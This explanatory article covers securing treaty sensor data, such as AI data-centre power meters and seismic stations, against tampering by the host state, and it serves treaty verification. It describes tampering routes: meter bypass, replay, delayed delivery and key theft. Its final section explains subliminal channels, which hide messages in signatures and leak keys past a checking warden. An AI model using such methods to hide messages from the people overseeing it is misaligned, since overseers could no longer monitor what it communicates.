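# Authenticating treaty sensor data against tampering by the host state

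## Why a sensor on the host's territory is hard to trust

Inspectors check some treaty compliance in person, but much of the checking relies on instruments, such as seismometers that record underground explosions, cameras in nuclear stores, and radiation detectors that count spent fuel bundles as they leave a reactor. Many of these instruments are inside the country under inspection and run for long periods with no inspector present. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states do not turn civil nuclear material into weapons, calls such an installation an unattended monitoring system. According to its *Safeguards Glossary* (IAEA, 2022), these systems can be used only with tamper indication, data authentication and encryption.

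Specialists in nuclear arms control call the two parties that depend on a treaty sensor the host and the monitor. The host is the state on whose territory the sensor stands, along with its companies. The monitor is the state or agency that relies on the readings. (Papers on AI agreements call them the Prover and the Verifier.) In a two-sided treaty, each state is usually host at home and monitor abroad, as Brotz points out in *Trusting Embedded Hardware and Software in Treaty Verification Systems*. The host controls the building, the power supply, the cables and nearly all the people who come near the device. A host that is cheating therefore has both a motive to falsify the readings and the best opportunity to do it.

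### The path of a reading

Suppose two rival states agree to limit how they use large collections of AI chips. Each declares its data centres, and the monitor wants to know how much computing each declared site has done. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, suggest putting meters on the units that distribute power to the servers. The monitor could then estimate the amount of computing from the power drawn over time and the energy efficiency of the chips.

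A host could gain from tampering even if it lowered a power meter's reading by no more than the meter's ordinary error. Parshall (2026), in *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*, estimates that one H100, a common Nvidia AI chip, needs about 1 kilowatt in a working server and about 1.6 kilowatts with its cooling. Good billing meters are accurate to between 0.1 and 0.5 per cent. At a site drawing 100 megawatts, 0.5 per cent is 500 kilowatts, enough to run and cool about 300 H100s. The draft treaty that Parshall works from sets its registration threshold at the equivalent of 16 H100s.

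A reading begins as current in a conductor, and the host's simplest way to cheat at this point is to route power around the meter without touching it. *Lightweight LSTM Model for Energy Theft Detection via Input Data Reduction* (2025) names two main methods of electricity theft, which are tampering with a meter so that it reports less and drawing power from the line before it reaches the meter. In a data centre, bypassing the meter would take a hidden cable or an unmetered backup generator, and Baker and colleagues list both among the things inspectors may have to look for. The meter would still correctly measure the current passing through it, and any signature on the result would be genuine. Brotz distinguishes whether the measurements are complete, which is a question about the whole system, from whether a given reading is correct, which is a question about the equipment.

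The host can also tamper with the sensor itself. In a meter for large loads, a current transformer first scales the current down. *Key Management Systems for Smart Grid Advanced Metering Infrastructure* (2018), a survey of smart-meter security, describes how interference with the transformer's output wires makes the meter read low, or even zero. *SoK* (Xiao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), a broader survey of physical attacks on sensors, divides a modern sensor into a transducer that turns the physical quantity into a weak electrical signal, circuits that amplify, filter and digitise the signal, a communication interface and a power supply. Each can let a false signal in. For example, wires act as antennas and pick up a strong electromagnetic field, and an input beyond the sensor's range is cut off at the maximum. Some of these attacks may work poorly outside a laboratory. But most of the studies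 it reviews assume an attacker who cannot touch the sensor, whereas the host can touch it and has months to practise, so the survey probably understates the danger.

There is nothing to encrypt or sign until the digitiser turns a voltage into a number. *Taxonomy and Challenges of Out-of-Band Signal Injection Attacks and Defenses* (2019) says that cryptography has mostly solved the problem of secure links between digital devices, but that "there is no way to authenticate the measurement itself".

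The host could also change the device itself by swapping a component, loading different firmware or arranging a fault at the factory. *SenTrojan* (2026) explores malicious features hidden in a sensor's circuits, which make a previously resistant sensor respond to chosen physical signals. Testing gives little protection against such changes. Tolk (2007), in *Authentication and Certification Approaches for Information Barriers*, describes the "hidden switch", a feature that lets an adversary make equipment perform correctly in tests and give altered results in use. A meter could measure a known load correctly in a hundred tests and still contain a hidden switch.

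### What a signature proves

The signing unit protects the digitized reading cryptographically. Its basic tool is the hash function, a public procedure that converts a message of any length into a short string, called the hash or message digest. Changing one digit of the reading produces a quite different digest, and nobody can in practice find a second message with the same digest. But a hash alone does not show who sent the reading, because the host could alter the number, hash the altered version and send both. The calculation must therefore include something the host does not know.

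A message authentication code uses a secret key shared by sender and receiver. The meter computes a short tag from the key and the reading, and the monitor uses the same key to recompute the tag and check that it matches. Without the key, the host cannot produce a matching tag. Sönmez Turan and Brandão (2024), in *Keyed-Hash Message Authentication Code (HMAC)*, a draft from the US standards institute NIST, note that this assurance does not transfer to third parties. The monitor can also make valid tags, so if it took a damning reading to an international body, the host could answer that the monitor had made it up.

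Digital signatures meet that objection with a pair of keys, as NIST's *Digital Signature Standard (DSS)* (2023) sets out. The meter hashes the reading and uses a private key to turn the hash into a signature. Anyone with the matching public key can hash the reading they received and check the signature against the result. The public key cannot make signatures, so the monitor can let the host use it to check every message without enabling the host to forge one. This protection depends on the private key staying secret, but the key is stored in the meter, inside the host's building, and the standard states that following it does not make a particular device secure.

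The IAEA requires slightly more than a valid signature. *Considerations for Joint Use of Equipment* (Tolk and Zendel, 2009), a presentation from Sandia National Laboratories in the United States and the IAEA, defines data authentication as a cryptographic process for assuring that data came from the designated sensor, in the appropriate time window, and that nobody modified them afterwards. The time window matters because the host could record a week of genuine, signed readings while the chips are nearly idle, then play them back during a forbidden training run with every signature still valid. The usual remedy is to add the time and a running number to each message before signing it, so that inspectors can recognize an old reading.

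Numbering the readings in sequence also exposes deletion, because a missing reading leaves a gap, but it cannot recover that reading. If the host cuts the cable, the monitor stops receiving data but can't tell why from that alone, because interference, accidental cable damage and lost bandwidth can also stop the data. The IAEA regularly collects "state of health" data from its instruments so that it can learn of a failure or tampering early enough to act.

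*Key Management Systems for Smart Grid Advanced Metering Infrastructure* notes that data can be tampered with at collection, in the meter's memory or on the network. Signing a reading before it reaches memory exposes changes made in memory or on the network, but not tampering at collection. Tolk and Zendel insist that data be authenticated before an adversary can modify it, which means placing the signing unit as close to the sensor as possible. They also want the sensor and cables inside a tamper-indicating enclosure, which shows attempts to open or pierce it.

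### Who touches the device last

The monitor therefore needs confidence in the device as well as in the data. American specialists use "authentication" for the work of making sure that equipment gives correct results, while the IAEA uses the word for the validity of data and speaks of "vulnerability assessment" for equipment, as Kouzes, Bratcher and colleagues explain in *Authentication Procedures* (2001). The longer term "equipment authentication" avoids this confusion. It means the process by which the monitor gains confidence that a device matches the agreed design and reports correctly. Certification is the process by which the host gains confidence that the device is safe in its facility and reveals no information beyond what the agreement allows. Brotz reduces both processes to a single test of whether the device has the agreed functions and no others.

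The host has reason to worry that a sensor could reveal more than agreed. Parshall and, earlier, Kimpson and colleagues found that the pattern of power draw distinguishes training a model from running one, so a meter that samples faster than agreed could reveal what a company is doing. The housing might also contain a radio or a microphone. Tolk's certification checks therefore include tests for radio, acoustic and cable-borne emissions, and a search for side channels, which are accidental clues in how a device behaves. For example, a short counting time in a radiation measurement would point to a strong source.

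MacArthur, Hauck and Thron (2012) write in *Simultaneous Authentication and Certification of Arms-Control Measurement Systems* that meeting either side's concerns alone is relatively straightforward. Meeting both is harder, because each side wants the last private inspection before use. If the monitor builds the power meter and ships it, the host takes it into a closed room to look for transmitters, and the monitor no longer knows what is inside. If the monitor then takes the meter away to examine it, the host's certification lapses and the host has to inspect it again, so the cycle never ends. Buying a commercial meter does not help. Brotz defines the provider of equipment as the last party to have had sole control of it, so a commercial meter that the host has ready before the inspectors arrive counts as the host's.

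Measures that reassure one side tend to worry the other. Neither will accept a "black box" from the other, meaning any element it does not fully understand. The monitor wants a sealed housing with a secret key inside, but to the host this looks much like a black box, and one that attaches unpredictable strings of digits to every message. The host prefers an information barrier, the hardware and procedures that release a sensitive measurement only as an agreed result. As MacArthur and colleagues point out, the barrier also keeps the monitor from seeing evidence it needs. Software makes the problem harder for both sides, because inspectors can check a simple circuit by eye or with X-rays, but not a program. Marleau (2015), in *Authentication Issues in Zero Knowledge Protocols*, describes a host worried about malicious firmware and an inspector unsure how anyone can know that the code does what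 it should.

MacArthur and colleagues are partly reassured by reciprocity (today's host is the monitor on the next visit) and by each side's power to veto a design. They also assume that both sides are committed to the agreement, and set aside the case in which one is not. That is reasonable for engineers designing an instrument together, but not for judging the instrument's readings, because verification exists for exactly that case. Reciprocity also does not restrain a state that deals with the IAEA, which inspects states but is not inspected by them. There are technical ways around the impasse, at least in theory. The monitor might pick at random from several identical devices. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes a scheme for AI data centres that needs no processor trusted by both sides.

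### The adversary the IAEA assumes

For its own equipment the IAEA starts from a much harsher premise. Tolk and Zendel call the assumed adversary the "National Level Threat" and give it these powers:

- It knows everything about the system except the passwords and the secret or private cryptographic keys.
- It can probably obtain a copy of the equipment on which to develop and rehearse an attack.
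- It has a nation's computing power, experts in cryptography and system penetration, and perhaps knowledge of software flaws that nobody has yet made public.
- It can manufacture exact counterfeits of enclosures and of other parts that a tampering attempt might damage.
- It has complete physical access to everything outside the tamper-indicating enclosures, including all signal cables.
- It can measure electromagnetic emissions, to learn for example when a triggered measurement is under way, and it can rearrange the scene around the sensor with shielding or radiation sources.

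It also has plenty of time at the site to study how the equipment behaves under conditions of its own choosing.

Most everyday protections for the power meter are useless against such an adversary. Keeping the design secret does not help because the adversary has the drawings and can also print a replacement for a numbered sticker across the lid. The monitor can rely only on the cryptographic keys and on the inside of an enclosure that nobody can open and replace without leaving a trace. Neither helps if a cable bypasses the meter.

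States and operators who work with the IAEA often resent the resulting restrictions and ask, "Why don't you trust us?" Tolk and Zendel reply that such trust would in many cases let the partner alter the equipment or the data, and the agency's conclusions would then no longer be independent. Only a directive from the IAEA's Director General could grant that much trust. Without one, the partner "must be viewed as a potential adversary" when equipment is designed, which is not an accusation against any particular state.

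People also ask whether anyone has ever tried to tamper with the IAEA's data or equipment. Tolk and Zendel maintain that without adequate equipment authentication, tamper indication and data authentication, the only valid answer is "I don't know". If a power meter with an ordinary lid and unsigned data ran for three years with nothing odd in its record, the monitor could not tell whether the host had left it alone or falsified the data well, and three more quiet years would not help. With seals and signatures, a clean record begins to count as evidence, but Kouzes and colleagues expect the cost and time of authentication to grow faster than the confidence it provides, and confidence to stay below 100 per cent however much the monitor spends.

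## Signing readings at the sensor and deciding who holds the keys

American engineers had to solve this problem in the late 1970s, when the United States was negotiating tighter limits on underground nuclear tests. Distant seismometers can miss a small explosion, especially if a cavity muffles it. Monitoring a low limit therefore requires stations 100 to 1,000 kilometres apart, which in a large country means putting them on the host's soil. In less than 18 months, Sandia fielded the National Seismic Station, an observatory meant to run unattended inside the host country.

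### One tag every second

Sandia National Laboratories' *Sandia Technology* (1989) describes how the station protected its readings. The station divided them into one-second blocks. A circuit called the authenticator combined each block with a secret key in its memory to compute a message authentication code, and the station transmitted the block and code together.

The station encrypted nothing, so the host could read every block immediately and check that the Americans were collecting only seismic data. The tag was the only part the host could not interpret, which left room for a subliminal channel, a message hidden in the tag.

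The authenticator was in the borehole beside the seismometers, and any attempt to raise the assembly destroyed the keys. A radiation shield kept anyone from probing for them. The circuit changed its key automatically at intervals, drawing on a stock large enough for several years, so the monitor had to visit much less often. But an intruder who read the memory once could forge data for years, so security depended heavily on the keys being destroyed before anyone could read them.

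The station produced one tag a second, or 86,400 a day. If a tag has r bits, a host without the key has a 1 in 2^r chance of guessing the right tag for a false block. If the tags had only 16 bits, allowing 65,536 values, a host that replaced every block for a day would on average get one or two past the check, and the monitor would see more than 86,000 failures. Hiding an explosion might take ten false blocks in a row, and the chance of guessing all ten 16-bit tags is 1 in 2^160. With 32-bit tags, a host that guessed once a second would wait 136 years on average for one success. The host also could not test its guesses in private, because checking a tag requires the key.

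These odds assume that the host learns nothing useful from genuine messages. Ross Anderson's textbook chapter *Nuclear Command and Control* gives a toy example where this assumption fails. A commander sends a three-digit number, which counts as genuine if it leaves a secret remainder, say 12, when divided by 337. Even numbers order an attack on one country and odd numbers an attack on another. An enemy who knows the scheme but not the secret has 1 chance in 337 of inventing a valid order. After seeing one valid order, the enemy can redirect the missiles with certainty by adding 337, which keeps the remainder but switches between even and odd. A treaty host sees every genuine message the station sends, so the tag must prevent the host from altering genuine messages as well as inventing new ones.

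The host can also search for the key instead of the tag. Every second it gets another block with the correct tag attached, and it can test keys against these pairs on its own computers without the monitor noticing. A machine testing a trillion keys a second would get through every 56-bit key in about 20 hours. For 128-bit keys it would need some ten billion billion years. Changing keys often helps when they are short, since a key that takes a month to find can't be used to forge new data if the station has already replaced it.

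### Old, missing and late messages

Sandia's Secure Sensor Protocol is a common design for small devices such as door switches, motion detectors and cameras. *CoCIM Data Authentication* (Brotz, 2019) gives its three rules. The device signs all data at the source. Every message includes a counter that goes up by one, which exposes replayed and missing messages. The enclosure destroys the private key when it detects tampering.

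Suppose the monitor has accepted message 5,000. If the host plays back message 3,200, the signature is valid but the number is too low, so the monitor rejects it. If the host removes messages 5,001 to 5,010, the next to arrive is 5,011, and the gap shows that exactly ten are missing. The host cannot renumber messages, because the signature also covers the number.

Numbering the messages prevents replay only if no number repeats under the same key. At one message a second, a 16-bit counter returns to zero after about 18 hours, and the host could then substitute old messages that show no activity and carry the right numbers. A 32-bit counter lasts 136 years at that rate. But the host also controls the power, so if the counter restarted at zero after an outage, the host could cut the power and replay the sensor's earlier messages from the beginning. The device must therefore store its count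 in memory that survives a power loss, or switch to a new key whenever it restarts.

Counters give less protection on sensors that are usually silent, such as a door switch that may have nothing to report for months. If the host blocks the message reporting that the door opened, and every message after it, no later number arrives to reveal the gap. If the sensor also sends a signed "nothing to report" message at fixed intervals, the monitor can tell within one interval that messages have stopped arriving.

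A host could also hold back every message for six hours and then deliver them all in the right order. The sequence numbers would show no gaps, and the host would have six hours to clean up before anyone asked questions. A signed timestamp exposes the delay, provided that the host cannot reset the clock. If the clock is set by satellite signals, the host may be able to reset it by imitating them.

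The monitor needs a second copy to recover missing data. Sandia's *Initial CTBT international monitoring system security findings and recommendations* (1996), an early evaluation of the test-ban network, recommends that stations keep a short-term archive. A station can resend a signed block a week later and its signature and number will still verify, so a host whose cable really did break can fill the gap.

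### Evidence for third parties

With a shared key, anyone who can check a tag can also forge one. This weakness grows with the number of members in a treaty, because every state that wants to check the data needs the key. *Authentication of data for monitoring a comprehensive test ban treaty* (1996), another Sandia paper, therefore recommends public-key methods for multilateral monitoring. *Authenticated In-Plant Process Monitor* (1993) describes a prototype that Sandia had already built. The prototype sampled up to sixteen industrial measurements twice a second and sent them in plain text with a digital signature, so that an inspectorate could share the data with others without fear of forgery.

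Signatures take more computing than authentication codes. Mukhortova and Afonin, in *Methodology For Monitoring the Correctness Of the Transmission Of Data*, compared the two methods for the readings that test-ban inspectors would send from their tablets. Authentication codes were faster and needed no system of certificates. The poster suggests using codes for bulk data and reserving signatures for critical evidence. That may suit an inspector who can tell which readings are critical, but nobody knows in advance which second of a seismic station's data will matter, so the station would have to sign everything. It could do this with little computing by tagging each block with an authentication code and then signing one hash that covers an hour of blocks.

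A signature convinces a third party only if nothing but the sensor could have used the private key. If the monitor made the key pair before it shipped the sensor, it may have kept a copy of the private key, and an accused host will say so.

The monitor can discredit its own evidence by leaking its copy of the private key. Suppose three years of signed readings show that the host complied, but a new government in the monitoring state wants to leave the treaty. If it publishes the key or lets somebody steal it, the readings no longer prove much, because someone else could have forged them. A host that held the key could do the same to readings that incriminated it.

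### A signature from each party

Simmons (1988), in *How to insure that data acquired to verify treaty compliance are trustworthy*, proposed a way out. Simmons, who worked at Sandia, took it for granted that host and monitor distrust each other and that both will cheat if they can. The solution links two or more private authentication channels, one from each party, so that each party needs to trust only the part it contributed. With modern signatures and three parties (a host, a monitor and an arbiter who may have to settle a dispute), it could work like this:

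1. Each party builds its own signing unit, generates a key pair for it and gives the public key to the other two.
2. The parties install all three units in one sealed package down the borehole, each wired directly to the digitiser.
3. For every block, each unit signs the readings, the block number and the time. The station sends the block in plain text with the three signatures attached.
4. Whoever receives the block checks all three signatures and rejects the block if any of them fails.

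The direct wiring is important because if the readings passed through the host's unit first, it could alter them, and the monitor's and arbiter's units would sign the altered version.

Simmons claimed four properties for the scheme. One is that no part of the data need be secret from any participant at any time. The example bears this out, since host, monitor and arbiter can all read each block and check every signature on it. (A signature, like a tag, can still carry a subliminal channel.)

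The scheme also prevents undetectable forgery unless all three parties collude. A host that wants to erase an explosion lacks the other two keys, and a monitor that wants to frame the host lacks the host's key. Even if the arbiter is secretly the host's ally, the two still lack the monitor's key. All three could forge a block together, but they could deceive only other states. A fourth state therefore has to trust that at least one of the three would refuse to take part, which is easy to believe when the host and monitor are real adversaries. In a treaty with a hundred members, some states might want units of their own, and the package would run out of room for them.

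According to the third claim, nothing one party does alone can reduce the others' confidence in the data. If the monitor publishes its key, forging a block still requires the host's and the arbiter's keys, so both can still trust the record. But if the package holds only two units, the host's and the monitor's, the host could respond to a damning reading by publishing its own key and saying that the monitor had used it to forge the block. The arbiter, with no key of its own in the borehole, could not rule this out. An arbiter therefore needs its own unit to get the full benefit.

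One party can still stop the flow of acceptable data. If the host's unit breaks down, every later block fails the check, which may benefit the host. Earlier blocks remain usable, and the host could have cut the power anyway, but the scheme adds two more units whose failure would stop acceptable data.

The last claim is that logic alone can persuade a third party that the data are authentic. When the monitor presents a block that seems to show an explosion, the arbiter finds three valid signatures, including one from its own unit. The host cannot plausibly say that the monitor made up the block, but it can still attribute the signal to a mine collapse or to somebody shaking the seismometer, which signatures cannot rule out.

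### Keys in the test-ban network

The largest system of this kind monitors compliance with the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which bans all nuclear explosions. According to CTBTO's *International Data Centre*, a page from the treaty's organisation in Vienna, the centre collects data from more than 300 facilities in the International Monitoring System and sends them to member states in raw and analysed form. The network includes seismic and other "waveform" stations, as well as stations that sample the air for radioactive particles and gases.

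Sandia's *Comprehensive test ban treaty international monitoring system security threats* (1996) reports that when design of the network began, there was no clear consensus on security requirements and no clear statement of the threats it should withstand. The Sandia evaluation that called for station archives also recommended signing the data and the commands sent to stations, and dividing trust in key management among several parties.

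Sandia National Laboratories' *Authentication of Data from the International Monitoring System (IMS)* (2014) describes the arrangement that followed. Each station has a security token, a small hardware module that generates the station's key pair internally. The public key goes through a secure portal to a certificate authority, which issues a certificate, a signed statement that the key belongs to that station. The data centre in Vienna and the national data centres can look up the certificates in a directory. Revocation lists record which certificates have stopped being valid and when.

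The station sends its readings in packets called frames. In equipment from the British maker Güralp, according to the company's *CD1.1 User Manual*, a hardware engine computes a signature from a hash of either a single channel's part of the frame or the whole frame. Signing each channel at its digitiser also protects the readings on the cable to the station's central computer. The data centre in Vienna and the national centres both check the signatures, so a state that distrusts the data centre can check them itself. The data centre does not use frames whose signatures fail the check to detect events.

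That last rule keeps forged data out of the analysis, but it also lets the host quietly exclude a station by spoiling its signatures. The failure may look like a configuration mistake, and such mistakes do happen. In *Improvements to the Standard Station Interface (SSI) software*, a 2019 poster by the organisation's own staff, Miljanovic, Marty and colleagues call the handling of keys and certificates "a frequent source of deployment problems".

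Commands to stations, including orders to calibrate an instrument or manage keys, are also signed, and the station authenticates them before acting. *SMConsole UserGuide*, a manual for Nanometrics equipment, describes a further check of each request against a stored list of authorised senders. Commands also need sequence numbers or timestamps. Otherwise, a host could record a genuine calibration order and replay it at a time of its choosing, and a seismometer measures ground motion poorly during calibration.

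The host's own side handles much of the key work. CTBTO's *Technical Training for PKI Operators for IMS Radionuclide and Waveform Stations*, a course for April 2026, teaches operators nominated by states to generate key pairs, request certificates and install them. This is practical for stations scattered across the world, but an ordinary certificate request, which proves that the sender has the private key, does not prove that the key exists only inside a token. An operator could generate the pair on a laptop, send an identical-looking request and keep a copy of the key for later forgeries. To exclude this, the secretariat needs a separate check, such as a witness when the operator generates the key or a token that can produce signed proof that it generated the key.

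The certificate authority could also certify a false key for a station and use it to sign invented data. Simmons's scheme would guard against both dangers by requiring signatures from more than one party. In the arrangement Sandia describes, the station's token signs the data and the authority certifies the token.

Replacing algorithms in such a network takes many years. The organisation adopted the US Digital Signature Standard in 1999, with keys of at most 1,024 bits and a hash function called SHA-1. Cryptographers later found weaknesses in SHA-1, and 1,024-bit keys came to seem too short. The replacement was ECDSA, a signature algorithm based on elliptic curves that is equally strong with much shorter keys. Sandia's 2014 slides already specify it, but the first deployments that Miljanovic and colleagues report, at stations in Brazil, Paraguay and Ukraine, date from 2018. The staff also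 needed an alternative to their preferred token, which cost more than 1,000 euros, after its maker announced in August 2017 that it would stop production. They added support for a 56-euro smart card and tested it at a station in Freyung, Germany.

### Where the curves came from

States that do not trust the United States had reason to be wary of ECDSA. All users of the algorithm have to agree on a curve, and the usual curves are those that NIST published in 2000. The standard derives part of each curve's equation from the hash of a "seed" number. Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (2026) recounts that the National Security Agency (NSA), the American signals intelligence service, supplied the seeds without explanation. If the agency knew of a rare class of weak curves, it could have tried seed after seed until the hash produced one.

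There were grounds for suspicion, because the NSA did put a backdoor into another standard, the random number generator Dual_EC_DRBG (Cook, 2026, *Cloud of suspicion lifted from NIST curves*). Treaty equipment had prompted a similar complaint. According to a mailing-list notice, *Seismic Data Authenticator* (1997), a 1992 Sandia report on the authenticator for a later seismic system cited deficient algorithms supplied by the NSA.

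In October 2026, Anthropic researchers using the company's AI model Claude found the origin of the NIST elliptic curve seeds. Whoever produced them had initialized an ordinary random number generator, drand48, with the time on the computer's clock, then tried its output twenty bytes at a time until a valid curve appeared. Valsorda (2026), in *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed*, independently rewrote the procedure and got the published seeds. For P-256, a widely used curve, the clock time was 01:52:34 UTC on 16 August 1997, and the 1,842nd candidate became the seed.

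This leaves little room for a deliberate choice. The years 1997 and 1998 contain about 63 million seconds. Even if the NSA could have picked any of them, and any of the first 16 suitable candidates after each, it would have had about a billion options, or 30 bits of freedom. The best-known proposal for how the agency might have rigged a curve needed 70 bits. The procedure yields about twice as many valid seeds as NIST published, and nobody knows why the others are missing. Valsorda allowed for this by counting 16 candidates.

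A distrustful state can have its own cryptographers run the generator and compare the results, so it need not rely on Anthropic, Valsorda or the NSA. The finding matters for the test-ban network because Sandia's slides cite FIPS 186-2, the edition of the US standard that lists these curves. The slides don't name the curve in use, and the 2019 poster refers only to those that the data centre's own software supports, but the network very likely uses one of NIST's.

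The state should now worry more about the token than the curve. ECDSA needs a fresh secret number for every signature, and an outsider who can predict that number can calculate the private key. A faulty or rigged random number generator in a token would therefore let the token's maker forge a station's data, even if the curve is sound. Newer signing methods derive the number from the key and the message, which removes most of this danger. Under Simmons's scheme, each party could also use its own algorithm and chip, so nobody would need to trust a foreign design.

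### Preparing for quantum computers

Valsorda remarks that the curves have been cleared just as they are about to be retired. A large quantum computer could work out an ECDSA private key from the public key, and Regenscheid's (2026) slides on NIST's plans list ECDSA among the algorithms to replace. The test-ban organisation's training agenda for April 2026 includes no quantum-resistant scheme.

The replacement signatures are large. Regenscheid gives 2,420 bytes for a signature under ML-DSA-44, the smallest version of NIST's main new scheme, whereas a P-256 signature takes 64 bytes. A seismometer with three channels, sampled 100 times a second at 24 bits, produces 900 bytes a second before compression. If the station signed every second, the signatures would add about 209 megabytes a day, more than twice the volume of the data. Signing every ten seconds would cut that to 21 megabytes but delay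 the check slightly. Shared-key codes resist quantum attack and are short, but they bring back the problem that the monitor could have forged its own evidence.

Some newer signature schemes have had less scrutiny than the old ones. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* reported an attack that significantly weakens HAWK, a scheme designed to resist quantum computers. No system in production was affected, but a treaty sensor may stay in the ground for decades, so its designers should assume they will have to change its algorithm at least once.

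Once somebody can compute the private keys, a host can disown even decades-old readings, just as it could if the monitor had leaked its key. The organisation could prevent this by hashing its archive while the present signatures are still secure, signing the hash with a newer scheme and giving copies to many states.

### Genuine signatures on false readings

Simmons's 1988 conclusion that "a complete technical solution is in hand" is fair for the problem as Simmons defined it, which assumes that a system for collecting the data already exists and that a cheat can only forge, modify or retransmit its output. On its own territory, a host can also run heavy machinery beside the borehole to drown out a faint signal, or feed filtered air to a station that looks for radioactive particles. The signatures would still be valid, as they are when a hidden cable bypasses a power meter. Sandia National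 Laboratories therefore treats signatures and station security as only half of the test-ban network's authentication. The other half is geophysical analysis, in which analysts watch a station's background for sudden changes and compare its signals with those from the rest of the network.

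## Hidden messages in authenticated data

A monitor that builds the signing device could send home prohibited information by hiding it in the tags or signatures, the only part of the data that the host cannot interpret. Simmons, the Sandia cryptographer who proposed signing units from each party, found this weakness in a plan to count missiles and named it the subliminal channel.

### A thousand silos

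*Nuclear Command and Control* describes a 1978 plan in which the United States was the host and the Soviet Union the monitor. Trucks would shuffle 100 missiles at random among 1,000 silos, so an attacker would have to destroy all 1,000. Moscow needed to know that there were no more than 100 missiles, without learning which silos held them. Each silo would therefore contain a Soviet sensor that detected whether a missile was present, signed that single bit and sent it to Moscow through an American facility.

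According to a 2018 ScienceBlogs post by Klaus Schmeh, based on an account Simmons wrote some twenty years after the events, the contractor TRW worked with the NSA on a sealed unit that was to hold the sensor, a transmitter and a Soviet-built cryptographic module. The Soviets would supply fresh values for each silo, the Americans would enter them, and the module would return "missile" or "no missile" with a checksum. More than 100 "missile" replies would mean a violation.

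All the experts had approved the protocol before it reached Sandia, which was only helping with the hardware. Simmons noticed that the Soviets could design the module to hide extra information in the checksum. Ten hidden bits in each reply would be enough to identify one of 1,000 silos, because 2^10 is 1,024. The Soviets could then list the silos that held missiles and aim at 100 targets instead of 1,000. The NSA agreed that this would work in theory but thought it would be easy to prevent.

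Parts of the story remain unclear. Simmons based some of the account's illustrations on old notes he no longer understood. A reader of Schmeh's blog objects that the SALT II arms treaty did not reduce Minuteman missiles, and Schmeh wonders whether Simmons confused them with the later MX. Each unit also stored a serial number that only the Americans could match to a silo, so the module would have needed some other clue to its location.

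Accounts of the cryptography differ too. *The Newton Channel* (Anderson, Vaudenay and colleagues) mentions a scheme based on discrete logarithms, while a commenter on Schmeh's post says that Simmons refers to Rabin's system, in which a signature is a square root modulo the product of two primes. Rabin's system fits better with Simmons's recollection in *The history of subliminal channels* (1998) that the first channels carried only a couple of bits. Each number that can be signed has four such roots, so the choice of root carries two bits. At that rate Moscow would have needed five replies to identify a silo, and a truck might have moved the missile by then. The United States never used the system, and Simmons put this down to cost.

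### What the warden can check

Simmons published the idea in 1983 as the "prisoners' problem". Two prisoners want to plan an escape, and the warden lets them exchange messages only if he can read them. They expect him to forge messages, so they authenticate every message they send. They hide the escape plan in the authentication. In a treaty, the prisoners are the monitor's device and headquarters, and the warden is the host.

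*The Subliminal Channel and Digital Signatures* (Simmons, 1985) explains how the host tries to protect itself against hidden messages. Suppose the device takes a 48-bit reading, adds 16 zeros and encrypts the result. The monitor accepts a message only if it decrypts to something ending in 16 zeros. With a two-key cipher, the host can hold the decryption key from the start and check each message before forwarding it, because that key cannot encrypt. With a shared key, the host could forge messages, so the monitor can hand over the key only after the exchange. The host then discovers any misuse only after the secret has left the country.

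The monitor can defeat even the earlier check. It secretly gives the device two encryption keys that both match the host's single decryption key. The device encrypts with the first key to send a hidden 0 and with the second to send a hidden 1. Whichever key the device used, the host decrypts the message and finds the agreed reading. To learn the hidden bit, the monitor encrypts that reading with both keys and sees which result matches the message it received.

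This makes forgery easier. With one key, 2^48 of the 2^64 possible encrypted messages are acceptable, and a random forgery passes with a chance of 1 in 2^16. With two keys, twice as many are acceptable, so the chance doubles to 1 in 2^15. In general, if a message has r bits of authentication and the device diverts l of them to a hidden message, r − l bits of protection remain. For the silos, this gives:

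| Authentication bits (r) | Hidden bits per reply (l) | Protection left (r − l) | Chance that one forged reply passes | Replies needed to name a silo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0 | 16 | 1 in 65,536 | – |
| 16 | 2 | 14 | 1 in 16,384 | 5 |
| 16 | 10 | 6 | 1 in 64 | 1 |
| 32 | 10 | 22 | 1 in 4,194,304 | 1 |

Even a six-bit authentication tag might have been enough for Moscow. To hide 20 extra missiles, the Americans would have had to forge 20 replies, each with a 1 in 64 chance of passing, and a single failure would have alerted Moscow. Longer tags protect the monitor better, but they also leave more bits that could carry hidden messages, so a host has reason to refuse tags longer than the monitor needs.

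### Why random numbers leave room

Many digital signatures can carry a hidden message without losing any protection. In the ElGamal scheme, which Simmons analysed in 1985, a signed message is three times as long as the message alone. One third is the message, another provides the authentication, and the remaining third is needed for neither, so it can carry a hidden message. Simmons (1993), in *Subliminal Channels in the Digital Signature Algorithm (DSA)*, points out that the US standard derives from ElGamal's scheme. The test-ban network's ECDSA also derives from that scheme.

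All three schemes need a fresh random number for each signature. Each number gives a different valid signature on the same reading. The host can confirm that a signature is valid but cannot tell why the device produced that one and not another.

The simplest way to exploit this is trial and error. Suppose ten prearranged bits of each signature carry the message to the monitor. The device tries one random number after another until those bits match the message, which takes about a thousand attempts. Each further hidden bit doubles the number of attempts, so twenty bits need about a million. A slow processor and a strict deadline for each signature therefore limit the leak, though not by much, because a processor a thousand times slower can hide only ten fewer bits in each signature.

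A monitor that knows the device's private key can receive far more hidden data. Anyone with the private key can calculate the random number from the reading and its signature, just as an outsider who predicts the random number can calculate the private key. The device can therefore use an encrypted message as its "random" number, and the monitor can recover the whole message. With the P-256 curve, each signature can carry nearly 256 bits. A power meter that signed one reading a second could send about sixteen extra 16-bit readings with each one, enough to show the host's power use in much finer detail than the two sides had agreed.

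Simmons notes in *A Secure Subliminal Channel (?)* that in the early schemes, anyone able to read the hidden messages can also forge signatures. A monitor that wants its evidence to convince other states should not hold the private key anyway. According to *Nuclear Command and Control*, designers decided that the package for seismic stations had to generate its own keys after both sides had sealed it. But a dishonest device can leak its key through its signatures by trial and error. At ten bits per signature, leaking a 256-bit key takes 26 signatures, after which the monitor can read the larger hidden channel and forge the record.

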